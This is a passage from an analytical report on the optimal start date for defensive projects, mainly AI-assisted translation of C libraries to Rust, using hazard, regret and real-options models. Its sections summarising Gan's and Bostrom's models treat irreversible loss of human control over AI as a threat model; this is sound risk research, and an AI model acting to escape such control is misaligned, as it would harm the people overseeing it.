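Public evidence on biological threats is scarcer and less direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area it tested, with models quickly passing expert baselines. DIGIT, summarizing the report, says that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at lab work they couldn't otherwise have done. These results suggest that the hazard is growing because more people could attempt an attack, but they don't show how many would try or succeed, so they can't be used to estimate its size.

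For an event with no precedent, one common convention is to count half an event, which over a 50-year record gives a hazard of 1% a year. A planner can then assume that the hazard grows from there as AI improves. Because a pandemic that could end civilization has no agreed price, the sensible measure is the chance that it arrives before the defense is ready. If a network of pathogen sensors takes three years to build and the hazard stays at 1% a year, that chance is 3.0% for a team that starts now and 3.9% for one that waits a year. If the hazard doubles every year, the chance is 9.6% for the first team and 19.5% for the second, so waiting adds about ten percentage points instead of about one.

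### The start date when the hazard rises

The formula for s* assumed a constant hazard. To drop that assumption, let h be the present hazard and let it grow at a continuous yearly rate k, so that it is h·e^(kt) after t years. A defense that starts at s is in use at s + D. If the total chance of arrival stays small, the expected loss until then is

hB·(e^(k(s+D)) − 1)/k

One more year of waiting adds hB·e^(k(s+D)) to this loss, while the price of the AI work falls at gL·e^(−gs) a year. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

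s* = [ln(gL/hB) − kD] / (g + k)

The team should start now if the result is negative. Setting k to zero gives the earlier formula. The derivation is new to this report and keeps the earlier assumptions except the constant hazard.

A growing hazard shortens the wait in two ways. First, the denominator is larger because the cost of waiting grows while the savings shrink. Second, the lead time adds the term kD. Starting a month later leaves the software exposed for one extra month, just after the defense would otherwise have come into use. The lead time drops out of the formula when the hazard is constant, because every month is equally dangerous, but a rising hazard makes that extra month more dangerous the longer the project takes.

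In the worked example, suppose the hazard doubles every year (k = 0.69) and deployment takes one year. The best wait is (0.83 − 0.69)/(2.30 + 0.69) = 0.047 years, or 17 days, down from 4.3 months. Most of the drop comes from the lead time, since a defense that took effect immediately would still justify a wait of 3.3 months. The table shows other combinations:

| Growth of the hazard | Lead time of 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
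|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 20% a year | 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 1.4 months |
| Doubles every year | 2 months | 17 days | Start now |
| Doubles every 6 months | 2 weeks | Start now | Start now |

Waiting those 17 days saves less than $1 million out of a total cost of about $244 million, so a real team should start immediately. A team that trusts the constant-hazard answer and waits 4.3 months pays about $26 million more than if it had started at once.

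With a three-year lead time, the shortest that the Great Refactor allows, and a hazard that doubles every year, the formula gives a start date five months ago. The approximation is poor over three years, because there is a 40% chance that the threat arrives in that time. But if we use the density instead, a year of delay still costs about $480 million at first, twice the $230 million that it saves.

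A rising hazard also makes a shorter lead time more valuable. If the rollout takes a year and the hazard doubles annually, getting the defense into use a month sooner prevents about $17 million of expected loss, compared with $8 million at a constant hazard. This strengthens the case for doing the slow work first, such as winning over library maintainers.

### Why cheap defense and cheap attack arrive together

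So far g and k have been separate inputs, but the same general models do both translation and attacks, and attackers buy tokens in the same market. A planner therefore can't have cheap translation without better-equipped attackers. AISI found that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also got less far. On narrower tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents.

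A simple way to connect the two rates is to assume that k = εg, where ε is the response of the hazard to the price of AI work. At ε = 1, a tenfold fall in price makes an attack ten times as likely. At ε = 0.3 it makes an attack twice as likely, which at a tenfold yearly fall is the doubling in the example above. The start-date formula becomes

s* = [ln(gL/hB) − εgD] / (g(1 + ε))

Faster progress now makes the work cheaper but also makes the end of the rollout more dangerous. With L and hB from the worked example, a one-year lead time and ε at 0.3, the best wait is at most 19 days, however fast prices fall, compared with at most 4.4 months under a constant hazard. If AI prices fall tenfold a year, waiting is worthwhile only when ε is below 0.36, meaning that the hazard grows less than 2.3-fold during the year of rollout.

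Nobody has measured ε, but there are good reasons to think it could be small. An attack also needs people who want to carry it out, a way to profit, and a way to avoid being caught, and none of these gets cheaper when tokens do. Defenders also have better access to the newest models. AISI describes the 4-to-7-month delay as preparation time for defenders who can use the strongest closed systems, and notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. Every flaw they fix in the old C code lowers the hazard, so ε could even be negative for a well-staffed project.

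These arguments are weaker for the libraries that Bradley and Sastry care about most. A library with one volunteer maintainer may have nobody to act on the flaws that AI finds. Defenders can use a preparation window of a few months to patch urgent flaws, but not to replace the code, because a rollout takes three to five years.

### Gan's model of when to do safety work

The closest published model of this problem is Gan's, though it covers AI labs rather than software libraries. In the model, a lab divides its growing computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The threat is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which has two kinds of hazard. *State hazard* accumulates for as long as a model of a given capability exists. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model and depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Pausing these advances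 therefore stops step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

Safety research lowers both kinds of hazard for the current model and all later ones. Let A be the cumulative hazard still to come, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the state hazard of standing still for a month. Pausing for a month then changes the total by about

mA − w

and the pause is worthwhile if this is positive. In the calibrated scenario, m is 0.086, A starts at 1.39 and w starts at 0.002, so the first month of pause removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The value turns negative after about 16 months of an 18-month run, when the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

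Gan then asks when a lab should take a 12-month pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research. Starting later could be better for two reasons. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from early models may no longer apply to later ones. But the hazard that comes before the pause then gets no benefit from it. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The last two columns show how many percentage points the pause removes:

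| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 3 times higher | All | Month 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 3 times higher | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

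If research productivity triples, waiting helps noticeably only when early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains three points. A cap on monthly hazard can change the answer. In the last row's scenario, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy a cap of 0.15 a month. Earlier pauses fail because research is still too unproductive to keep the final models under the cap.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, along with its guess that a safety regime would cut the risk to 40%, and fits the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, to those numbers. Gan describes the magnitudes as judgments rather than estimates, and the ranking of start dates depends on them. The model also treats the rival's progress as a fixed deadline, so the rival can't respond.

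For other defensive projects, the most useful part of Gan's model is how well early work keeps its value. A library translated into Rust still blocks memory-safety flaws when attackers have better models, which matches the rows of Gan's table where all early knowledge still applies. A tool that catches misbehavior in one generation of AI systems may be useless for the next. The comparison has limits, because Gan's lab can stop the progress that creates the danger, while a team translating C code can't stop attackers from getting better models. AI prices may also fall tenfold in a year, much more than the threefold gain in Gan's table.

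### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched. Waiting makes a launch safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence (a constant 2.5% risk of death each year) and another 1,400 years after a successful launch.

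In the simplest version, as with AI prices, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to a fixed level that doesn't depend on where it started. That level is about 19% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about 3% if it halves the risk every year. The best wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress, as with the price decline. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if safety improves by 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and about a year at 99%.

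In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up sharply once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% a year for the year after that, and then more slowly. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause at that point is between zero and 1.3 years in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. It is often best to reach that point sooner and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

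Gan's main scenario favors pausing at the beginning and Bostrom's favors pausing near the end, mostly because they make different assumptions about safety research. Gan keeps its productivity constant by default, while Bostrom expects a burst of progress late on. Gan's lab also faces danger from every intermediate model, but in Bostrom's basic version AI does no harm before launch. When Bostrom doubles the background death rate from the moment the system exists, the best pause in one scenario shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. A rising hazard likewise shortens the best delay for the translation project.

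Their goals differ too. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and says an analysis that included future generations would have to consider other factors. Gan measures what customers lose from a pause but doesn't weigh that against the risk. Both use assumed numbers, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his.

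## Finding which input moves the start date

The formula for the best start date uses L, g, h and B, and the evidence for each is rough. To see which errors matter, a planner can change one input at a time and hold the rest at their values in the worked example: $100 million of AI work, prices that fall tenfold a year, a 5% hazard and an avoidable loss of $2 billion. The last column below shows how much a team loses if it keeps the 4.3-month plan when the changed value is the true one.

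| Input | Value | Best start (months) | Loss from keeping the 4.3-month plan ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in price per year | 3-fold | 1.0 | 4 |
| | 5-fold | 3.5 | under 1 |
| | 10-fold (baseline) | 4.3 | 0 |
| | 13-fold | 4.4 | under 1 |
| | 100-fold | 4.0 | under 1 |
| L | $10 million | now | 31 |
| | $50 million | 0.7 | 8 |
| | $200 million | 8.0 | 13 |
| | $1 billion | 16.3 | 291 |
| h | 0.5% a year | 16.3 | 29 |
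| | 2.5% a year | 8.0 | 7 |
| | 10% a year | 0.7 | 17 |
| | 50% a year | now | 275 |

The table has no rows for the avoidable loss B because doubling B has the same effect as doubling h, since either one doubles hB. The 50% row uses the exact chance of arrival because the approximation hB·s is about a tenth too high there.

The best wait is longest when prices fall about 15-fold a year, and shorter when they fall more slowly or more quickly. A faster decline makes it worth holding out for a lower price, but prices also reach that level sooner. The target price, hB/g, is $91 million if prices fall threefold a year, $43 million at tenfold and $22 million at 100-fold.

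Anyone who expects the price of AI labor to fall between 5-fold and 100-fold a year, which covers most published estimates, can use almost any figure in that range. Only a slow decline changes the answer much. Below about 2.7-fold a year, no wait is worthwhile, and at Zhu's market-wide rate of 1.7-fold, a team that waits 4.3 months loses about $20 million.

### A tenfold error moves the date by a fixed amount

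Written out, the formula is

s* = (ln g + ln L − ln h − ln B) / g

L, h and B each appear in the formula only as a logarithm, so a tenfold error in any of them moves s* by ln 10/g, whatever the input's original value. At a tenfold yearly decline, that shift is exactly one year, and a twofold error moves s* by 3.6 months. With a 0.5% hazard the best start is 16 months away, but with a 50% hazard the formula gives a date about eight months ago, so the team should start now.

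The other inputs matter less when prices fall faster. The same tenfold error moves the start date by 2.1 years if prices fall only threefold a year, and by six months if they fall 100-fold.

The logarithm keeps the date fairly stable, but errors in the inputs can still be expensive. A tenfold larger L and a tenfold smaller h both move the best start to 16.3 months, so a team that keeps the old plan buys the job too early. That mistake costs $291 million with the larger L, because the job is $1 billion, and $29 million with the smaller h, because the job is $100 million.

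### What it costs to miss the date

At the best start date the work costs hB/g. A team that starts x years later pays (hB/g)·e^(−gx) for it and adds hB·x in expected losses. Subtracting the cost of starting on time gives the regret:

R(x) = (hB/g)·(e^(−gx) − 1 + gx)

A negative x means starting early. The formula assumes that s* is not negative and that the hazard is constant. For small errors R is close to hB·g·x²/2, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. In the worked example:

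| Error | Cost of starting that much early ($ million) | Cost of starting that much late ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.3 months | 20 | 12 |
| 6 months | impossible | 20 |
| 12 months | impossible | 61 |
| 24 months | impossible | 157 |

Starting too early costs slightly more than starting too late by the same number of months, because the price of AI work falls fastest at the beginning. But the loss from starting too early is limited, because nobody can start before today. It is at most $20 million here, and in general it is less than L, the total the team spends on AI work if it starts now. The loss from starting too late has no limit, because once the work is nearly free, each further year of delay costs the full hB.

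If the hazard doubles every year and the rollout takes a year, starting a year too late costs roughly $180 million, compared with about $60 million when the hazard is constant. A planner who is sure of the right date to within a couple of months can ignore the asymmetry between starting early and starting late. One who might be wrong by a year, or who suspects that the threat is growing, should lean toward starting early.

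### Changing all the inputs together

A one-at-a-time table shows what happens if one estimate is wrong and the others are right, but in practice all of them will be somewhat wrong. In the worked example gL is 2.3 times hB, so any one of the four inputs can be off by a factor of 2.3 before the answer becomes "start now". If L is too high and h and B are both too low, the answer changes when each is off by a factor of 1.32.

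The table also doesn't show how the inputs interact. At a 5% hazard, changing the price decline from 3-fold to 100-fold moves the best start date by about three months. At a 0.5% hazard, the same change moves it from 26 months to 10.

A joint test catches both problems:

1. Give each input a range and a distribution.
2. Draw a pace of AI progress, then draw the price decline, the hazard and the hazard's growth to match it.
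3. Work out the total cost of starting now, in one month, in two months and so on.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, average the cost of each start date, and choose the date with the lowest average.

The second step needs evidence about how the inputs move together. One possible source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. The models also estimate how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

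A simple case can be solved without simulation. The price decline is fixed at tenfold, and the planner is 90% sure of L and B to within a factor of three either way and of h to within a factor of ten. Each of the three follows a bell curve on a log scale, independently of the others. These ranges are assumptions, though a record with only one past disaster leaves h at least that uncertain. The median best start remains 4.3 months from now, with a 31% chance that the team should start now and a 19% chance that it should wait more than a year.

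The best date to commit to is today, not any of these middle values. The total cost is the sum of L·e^(−gs) and hB·s, so the best fixed date depends on the averages of L and hB, not their medians. The average L is $125 million. The average hB is $333 million a year, more than three times its median, because a hazard ten times higher than expected adds far more to the loss than a hazard ten times lower removes. Waiting therefore saves $288 million a year at first but costs $333 million a year. A team that waited 4.3 months would pay about $35 million more on average than one that started at once.

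Only some correlations matter. If attacks are likelier in the worlds where they do more harm, the average of hB rises further, reaching $531 million when the correlation between the logarithms of h and B is 0.5.

A link between fast price declines and high hazards, however, doesn't change the best fixed date, because the two inputs are in separate terms of the sum. Suppose prices fall either 3-fold or 30-fold a year and the hazard is either 2.5% or 10%, with even odds on each. The best date to commit to is 2.6 months from now, whether or not the high hazard always comes with the fast decline. The link does change the best date in each scenario, so it matters to a team that can adjust its plan as evidence comes in.

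### How wrong forecasts have been

The ranges in a joint test should be at least as wide as the errors that forecasters have actually made. The best recent record of such errors, for AI capabilities, is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached three hours in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

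Company leaders were the main exception. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He attributes his own misses to assuming that progress would fall partway back to its older, slower trend, and to not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

For a defensive project, these errors most directly affect the feasibility date. A planner who puts that date years too late will hire people for work that AI could soon do for less. But the same errors make the threat look further away than it is.

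That happened with cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals with short timelines, on forecasts for the end of 2025. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and about a test of machine-learning engineering, and slightly too optimistic about routine programming. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, AI had scored 35%, and the median forecast was 62%. The actual score was 82%. Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. (One such event says little, since things with a 30% chance happen often.)

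Some of the Cybench forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. That possibility matters for any hazard estimate that relies on what developers report.

The closest thing to a scored forecast of real-world threats is the yearly forecast by FIRST, an association of security response teams, of growth in the CVE list, the public catalog of software flaws. Its 2025 forecast was off by about 7%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), but DIGIT reports that its 2024 forecast was too low by more than 6,000 CVEs.

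The 2026 forecast did worse, though how much worse depends on the version. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) found 46% more entries from January to April than FIRST had predicted, and raised the forecast for the year from 43,757 to 65,632. But Infosecurity Magazine gives FIRST's median as 59,427, with a 90% interval from about 30,000 to 118,000. Gamblin's new total is 10% above that median.

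Gamblin's revised projection was also wrong. It predicted 5,499 new entries for August, but Google counted 10,740, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). Part of the gap is a difference in method, since Google's count for January was also higher than Gamblin's. After adjusting for that, the actual number was still about 1.7 times the projection, only three months after Gamblin made it.

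However, the number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of hazard. Gamblin attributes most of the early increase to two organizations that were cataloging more flaws, many of them already known, and finds that fewer than 1% of their new entries need immediate action. The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure. Greig reports 141 of these in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the yearly pace rose by about two thirds. If expected losses grow at that rate and the rollout takes a year, the best wait in the worked example falls from 4.3 months to 1.4.

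Nobody seems to have scored forecasts of AI prices. The closest case is the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was a question in a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and skilled forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with exceptional records) expected a 2024 price of $4.50 a kilogram and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Costs can therefore fall more slowly than well-informed people expect, even though the same forecasters badly underestimated AI.

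In that tournament, a simple extrapolation of the current trend beat the individual forecasters, and combining their forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Extrapolation still fails when the trend breaks, as it did for Gamblin. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was not correlated with their views on existential risk, so a planner can't choose a hazard for a catastrophe by asking whoever has the best short-term record.

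Across these cases, forecasts one or two years ahead were often wrong by a factor of about two. Estimates of rare disasters vary far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. If "a few decades" means 30 years, the yearly hazards are about 0.08% and 1%. That gap moves the start date by about 13 months when prices fall tenfold a year, even though Amodei's figure covers only extinction, a narrower event than catastrophe.

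### Which input to research

A planner can now decide where more research would help:

1. **Write down the start date you would choose today.** An input matters only if a better estimate would change that date.
2. **Give each input a low and a high value.** A factor of two either way is a reasonable minimum for anything forecast a year or more ahead, and a hazard with little history needs about a factor of ten.
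3. **Calculate the loss from keeping today's plan at each end.** Rank the inputs by that loss and not by how many months the date moves.
4. **Run the joint test.** See how much of the spread in best dates comes from each input.
5. **Compare the possible loss with the cost of finding out.** Drop any input that no study could narrow before the decision is due.

Working backwards from the plan can also help, by finding the input value at which it stops working. Gan does this for the productivity of safety research. In Gan's scenario, a lab has at most 30 months to make its final model 57 times less dangerous. With all computing power on safety, that takes 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, so the plan can't work if true productivity is less than 0.57 times the assumed value. Above that threshold the plan may still fail, because the lab also needs computing power for development. But a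 regulator who finds that productivity is below the threshold can reject the plan without knowing the exact figure. In the worked example, the thresholds that decide whether waiting is worthwhile are a price decline of 2.7-fold a year, an L of $43 million, a hazard of 11.5% and an avoidable loss of $4.6 billion.

For the translation project, the hazard deserves the most attention and the price decline the least, although the price decline has the most published research. In the joint example, the hazard accounts for 69% of the variance in ln(gL/hB), which sets the start date, while L and B account for about 16% each. But the hazard is the hardest input to estimate, and a year spent studying it would cost more than most of the errors in the table. L is much cheaper to learn, because a trial on a random sample of files measures it directly.

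If L is small, a project needs no further research on its start date, because starting now can't lose much. The Great Refactor should start now if it would cost the $31 million that the Bun port suggested. If writing the missing tests doubles that, the best wait is two months, but starting today loses only $3 million. With the $5 million that Bradley and Sastry budgeted for tokens, the expected loss per year would have to be almost nine times smaller before waiting was better than starting now.

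A long rollout combined with a growing threat can also be enough to rule out waiting. If the hazard doubles every year and the rollout takes three years, waiting is better only when gL is more than eight times hB. In the worked example, gL is only 2.3 times hB.

A decision to wait can be just as stable. For a billion-dollar project against a threat with a 0.5% hazard and a $2 billion loss, the best wait is 28 months, and even a tenfold error only shortens it to 16 months. The team doesn't need an exact date yet and can check again in a year.

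A funder who faces an unpriced catastrophe with a fixed budget starts as soon as the budget covers the work, however high or low the hazard is. Better hazard estimates may change which project the funder chooses, but they can't change when this project should start.

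## Learning before committing

The calculations so far assume that a team chooses a start date once and keeps to it. A team that can learn something useful first may do better, because it can start at once if the news is good and wait if it is bad. The option value of this flexibility is a reason to wait even if prices are not falling.

### Why break-even is not enough

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a project that an investor can postpone but can't undo, and whose benefits and cost both change unpredictably. They found that, with reasonable inputs, the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost, whereas the usual rule is to invest when the expected benefits exceed the cost.

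Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows the value of waiting with a small example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. At 10% interest the factory is worth $1,100, so building it today brings an expected profit of $300. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, has an expected profit of $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86. Building at once is better only if the factory costs less than $642, meaning it is worth at least 1.7 times its cost.

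In the general version of the problem, the firm should wait until the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

Here σ is the yearly volatility of the benefits, μ is their growth rate and r is the discount rate. When r is 10% and μ is 2.5%, a volatility of 22% gives McDonald and Siegel's factor of two, and a volatility of 45% gives a factor of 3.3.

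The higher bar applies only if the firm can't recover its money, can delay, and would learn something by delaying, though Dixit and Pindyck stress in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that the information is never complete. The expected loss from waiting must also be small. If waiting exposed the widget firm to an extra expected loss of more than $86, about a tenth of the factory's cost, it should build at once. In the Great Refactor example, a year's expected loss equals the full $100 million cost of the work.

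### Waiting a month to buy security

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied this reasoning to security spending in 2003, and *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues, 2015) reworks their example. A company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will learn which after the first month. Hiring them now has an expected net benefit of $440,000. Waiting a month and hiring them only if the losses are high has an expected net benefit of $600,000, so the company should wait.

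This may help explain why companies often spend on security only after a breach. The retailer Target had already planned to spend about $100 million on chip-enabled payment cards, and it sped up the plan after discovering a major breach in December 2013.

But a small risk of another breach can cancel the $160,000 advantage of waiting. Suppose there is a 1% chance of another breach during the month that would cost $16 million and that the consultants would have stopped. The expected loss from waiting is then also $160,000.

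The 2015 version adds a way to learn without waiting. The company joins a group whose members report their breaches to each other, and these reports let it predict with 85% accuracy whether its own losses will be high. It hires at once if it predicts high losses and otherwise waits the month. The expected benefit is $646,000, which is more than the company would get by always waiting, and this would hold at any accuracy above 72%. The numbers are hypothetical, but planners of the Great Refactor can likewise learn a lot from the published costs of other people's ports.

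### What only the work can reveal

Some uncertainties can be resolved only by doing the work. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992) distinguishes two kinds of cost uncertainty that call for opposite responses.

The first is technical uncertainty about how much effort the project will take. Suppose a first phase costs $1, after which there is an even chance that the project is finished and an even chance that it needs another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so a firm that commits to finishing loses $0.20 on average. But a firm that pays for the first phase and quits if it needs the second has an expected gain of $0.40. It would learn nothing by waiting, so it should start the first phase now.

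The second kind concerns input prices, which change whether or not the firm is working on the project. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with even odds. Investing now gains $0.20, while waiting gains $0.60 on average, because the firm will invest only if the cost falls to $2.

AI translation has both kinds of uncertainty. The price of a token changes whether or not anyone starts translating. But someone has to translate an old C library to find out how many tokens it needs, including those spent on failed attempts and on writing missing tests. This is a reason to translate a little now, even when most of the work should wait for cheaper AI.

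Outside estimates differ too much to settle the second question. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. Sumner estimated that porting Bun manually would cost $1.57 a line. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a program at the US defense research agency DARPA that pays six teams to automate translation from C to Rust.

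### Deploy, pilot or wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* puts committing, testing and waiting into one model. Its author, Gaurav Tewari, works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software. Tewari discloses that the subject could affect the value of the firm's holdings. The model is about companies adopting AI, so it doesn't include a threat that could arrive while they wait.

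There are two dates. AI has quality m₀ at the first and an uncertain quality M, with average μ, at the second. A company with internal capability k earns A·k·m in each period that it runs AI of quality m, and setting up the system costs I, which it can't recover. With δ as the discount factor, the three choices are worth:

- Deploy now: A·k₀·m₀ − I + δA(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]
- Pilot now, then decide: −p + δ·E[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]
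- Wait, then decide: δ·E[max(A·k₀·M − I, 0)]

Running the full system adds d to the company's capability, while a pilot costs p and adds ℓ. An early system captures a share ρ of AI's later improvement without a new set-up cost. This share is low if the system is built around one vendor's model and high if the company can easily swap models.

A company that pilots or waits can abandon the project if AI disappoints, so the formulas for those two choices include no loss at the second date. More uncertainty about M therefore makes both choices more valuable. It doesn't change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average of M.

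Now suppose that AI is expected to improve faster, by the same amount in every outcome. Waiting becomes more attractive relative to deploying if

k₀ · (chance that a company that waits will later deploy) > ρ(k₀ + d)

The left side is the waiting company's gain from better AI, which it gets only if it later deploys. The right side is the early system's gain. In Tewari's baseline, k₀ is 0.8 and d is 0.2. With those values, if an early system captures 20% of later progress, faster progress favors waiting when the chance of deploying later is above 25%. For a pilot, k₀ + ℓ replaces k₀ on the left, and the chance of deploying later is that of a company with the pilot's extra capability.

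A pilot beats waiting if it costs no more than the improvement it brings to the later decision:

p ≤ δ·E[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(A·k₀·M − I, 0)]

An impressive demonstration that teaches the company nothing lasting has an ℓ near zero, so it isn't worth much at any scale.

Tewari's numerical experiments set I at 2, p at 0.12 and today's AI quality at 1:

| Expected future AI quality | Share of progress captured (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
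|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

With an expected quality of 1.8, the company should pay up to 0.22 for the pilot, nearly twice its cost. For deployment to be the best choice, an early system must capture 66% of progress at an expected quality of 1.4, 48% at 1.8 and 73% at 2.4. Moderate progress helps a flexible early system, but very fast progress helps the pilot even more. Tewari chose the inputs to make all three choices appear and doesn't offer them as estimates.

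### Adding a threat to the model

Tewari briefly allows for competitors by subtracting a cost of delay from the values of piloting and waiting. A threat can be included by subtracting the expected loss between the two dates, although this extension is not Tewari's. In the second row of the table, deploying is worth more than piloting once that loss exceeds 0.215 in the table's units, or 11% of the set-up cost. In the fourth row, the threshold is 0.71, or 36%. If the dates are a year apart and the expected loss is 100% of the set-up cost, as in the Great Refactor example, deploying at once has the highest value in every row.

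If piloting and waiting leave the software equally exposed, the threat doesn't change which ranks higher. But a pilot that translates the most dangerous libraries first protects some of the software, so it has a smaller x than waiting does. A company's AI pilot doesn't have this advantage.

The option to abandon the project is also worth less for a defense than in Tewari's model. A company that decides against AI at the second date gets zero, but a funder who decides against a defense still loses an expected hB a year to the threat. The zeros in the pilot and wait formulas should therefore be negative.

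The share ρ matters little for translation, because finished Rust code keeps its value as AI improves, but it matters a lot for a tool that monitors AI systems for misbehavior.

### What a test translation is worth

Suppose the AI part of the Great Refactor is equally likely to cost $30 million or $300 million at today's prices. The Bun port implies roughly the first figure. The second might apply if most libraries need new tests and many attempts. The other inputs come from the worked example, in which prices fall tenfold a year and the expected loss is $100 million a year.

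Without a test, the team has to plan for the average cost of $165 million. The best single start date is then seven months away, for an expected total of $101 million. If the work costs $30 million, the team should instead start today, for a total of $30 million. If it costs $300 million, the team should wait ten months, for a total of $127 million. A team that knew in advance which case applied would pay $79 million on average, so a perfect and instant test is worth about $23 million.

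A real test takes time, during which a cheap project sits idle. The test is worth $21 million if the result takes one month, $17 million if it takes three, $8 million if it takes six, and nothing if it takes a little over eight. Errors also lower the test's value. An instant test that is right 85% of the time is worth only $9 million, because it sometimes leads the team to buy a $300 million job far too early.

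Translating a random 1% of the code would cost $300,000 or $3 million, depending on which case is true. The team can keep the translated code, so the simplest plan is to start the project today with this sample and stop if the bill runs high. If the sample goes quickly, this plan costs about $80 million on average, almost as little as if the team knew in advance which case was true. The plan works because the team buys tokens a little at a time. It would work less well for a sensor factory, where the first decision commits most of the money.

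By contrast, if L is either $10 million or $40 million, the team should start now either way and skip the test. If L is either $100 million or $300 million, the team should wait either way, and the test's only benefit is a better start date, worth about $6 million.

### When waiting teaches nothing useful

The hazard is the most influential input, but it is hard to learn by waiting. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5% or 20% a year. A year without an attack would raise the chance that it is 5% from 50% to only 54%, because a quiet year is likely either way. With L at $100 million, knowing the true hazard today would be worth about $10 million. Waiting a year for this weak evidence would add about $230 million in expected losses and save $90 million on the work. A successful attack would settle the question, but too late to prevent the damage.

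Waiting for agreement on AI timelines has the same flaw. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only rushed responses remain possible.

Other unknowns do resolve in time:

| Unknown | What reveals it | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed per line | Translating a random sample | Test now |
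| Whether AI can handle the hardest libraries | Each new model | Rerun the same sample on major releases |
| Price of a token | Time | Check price lists, but don't wait just to learn this |
| Hazard | Attacks, shared incident reports, tests of attackers' AI | Use what others publish, and don't wait for certainty |

### What to test, and how much of it

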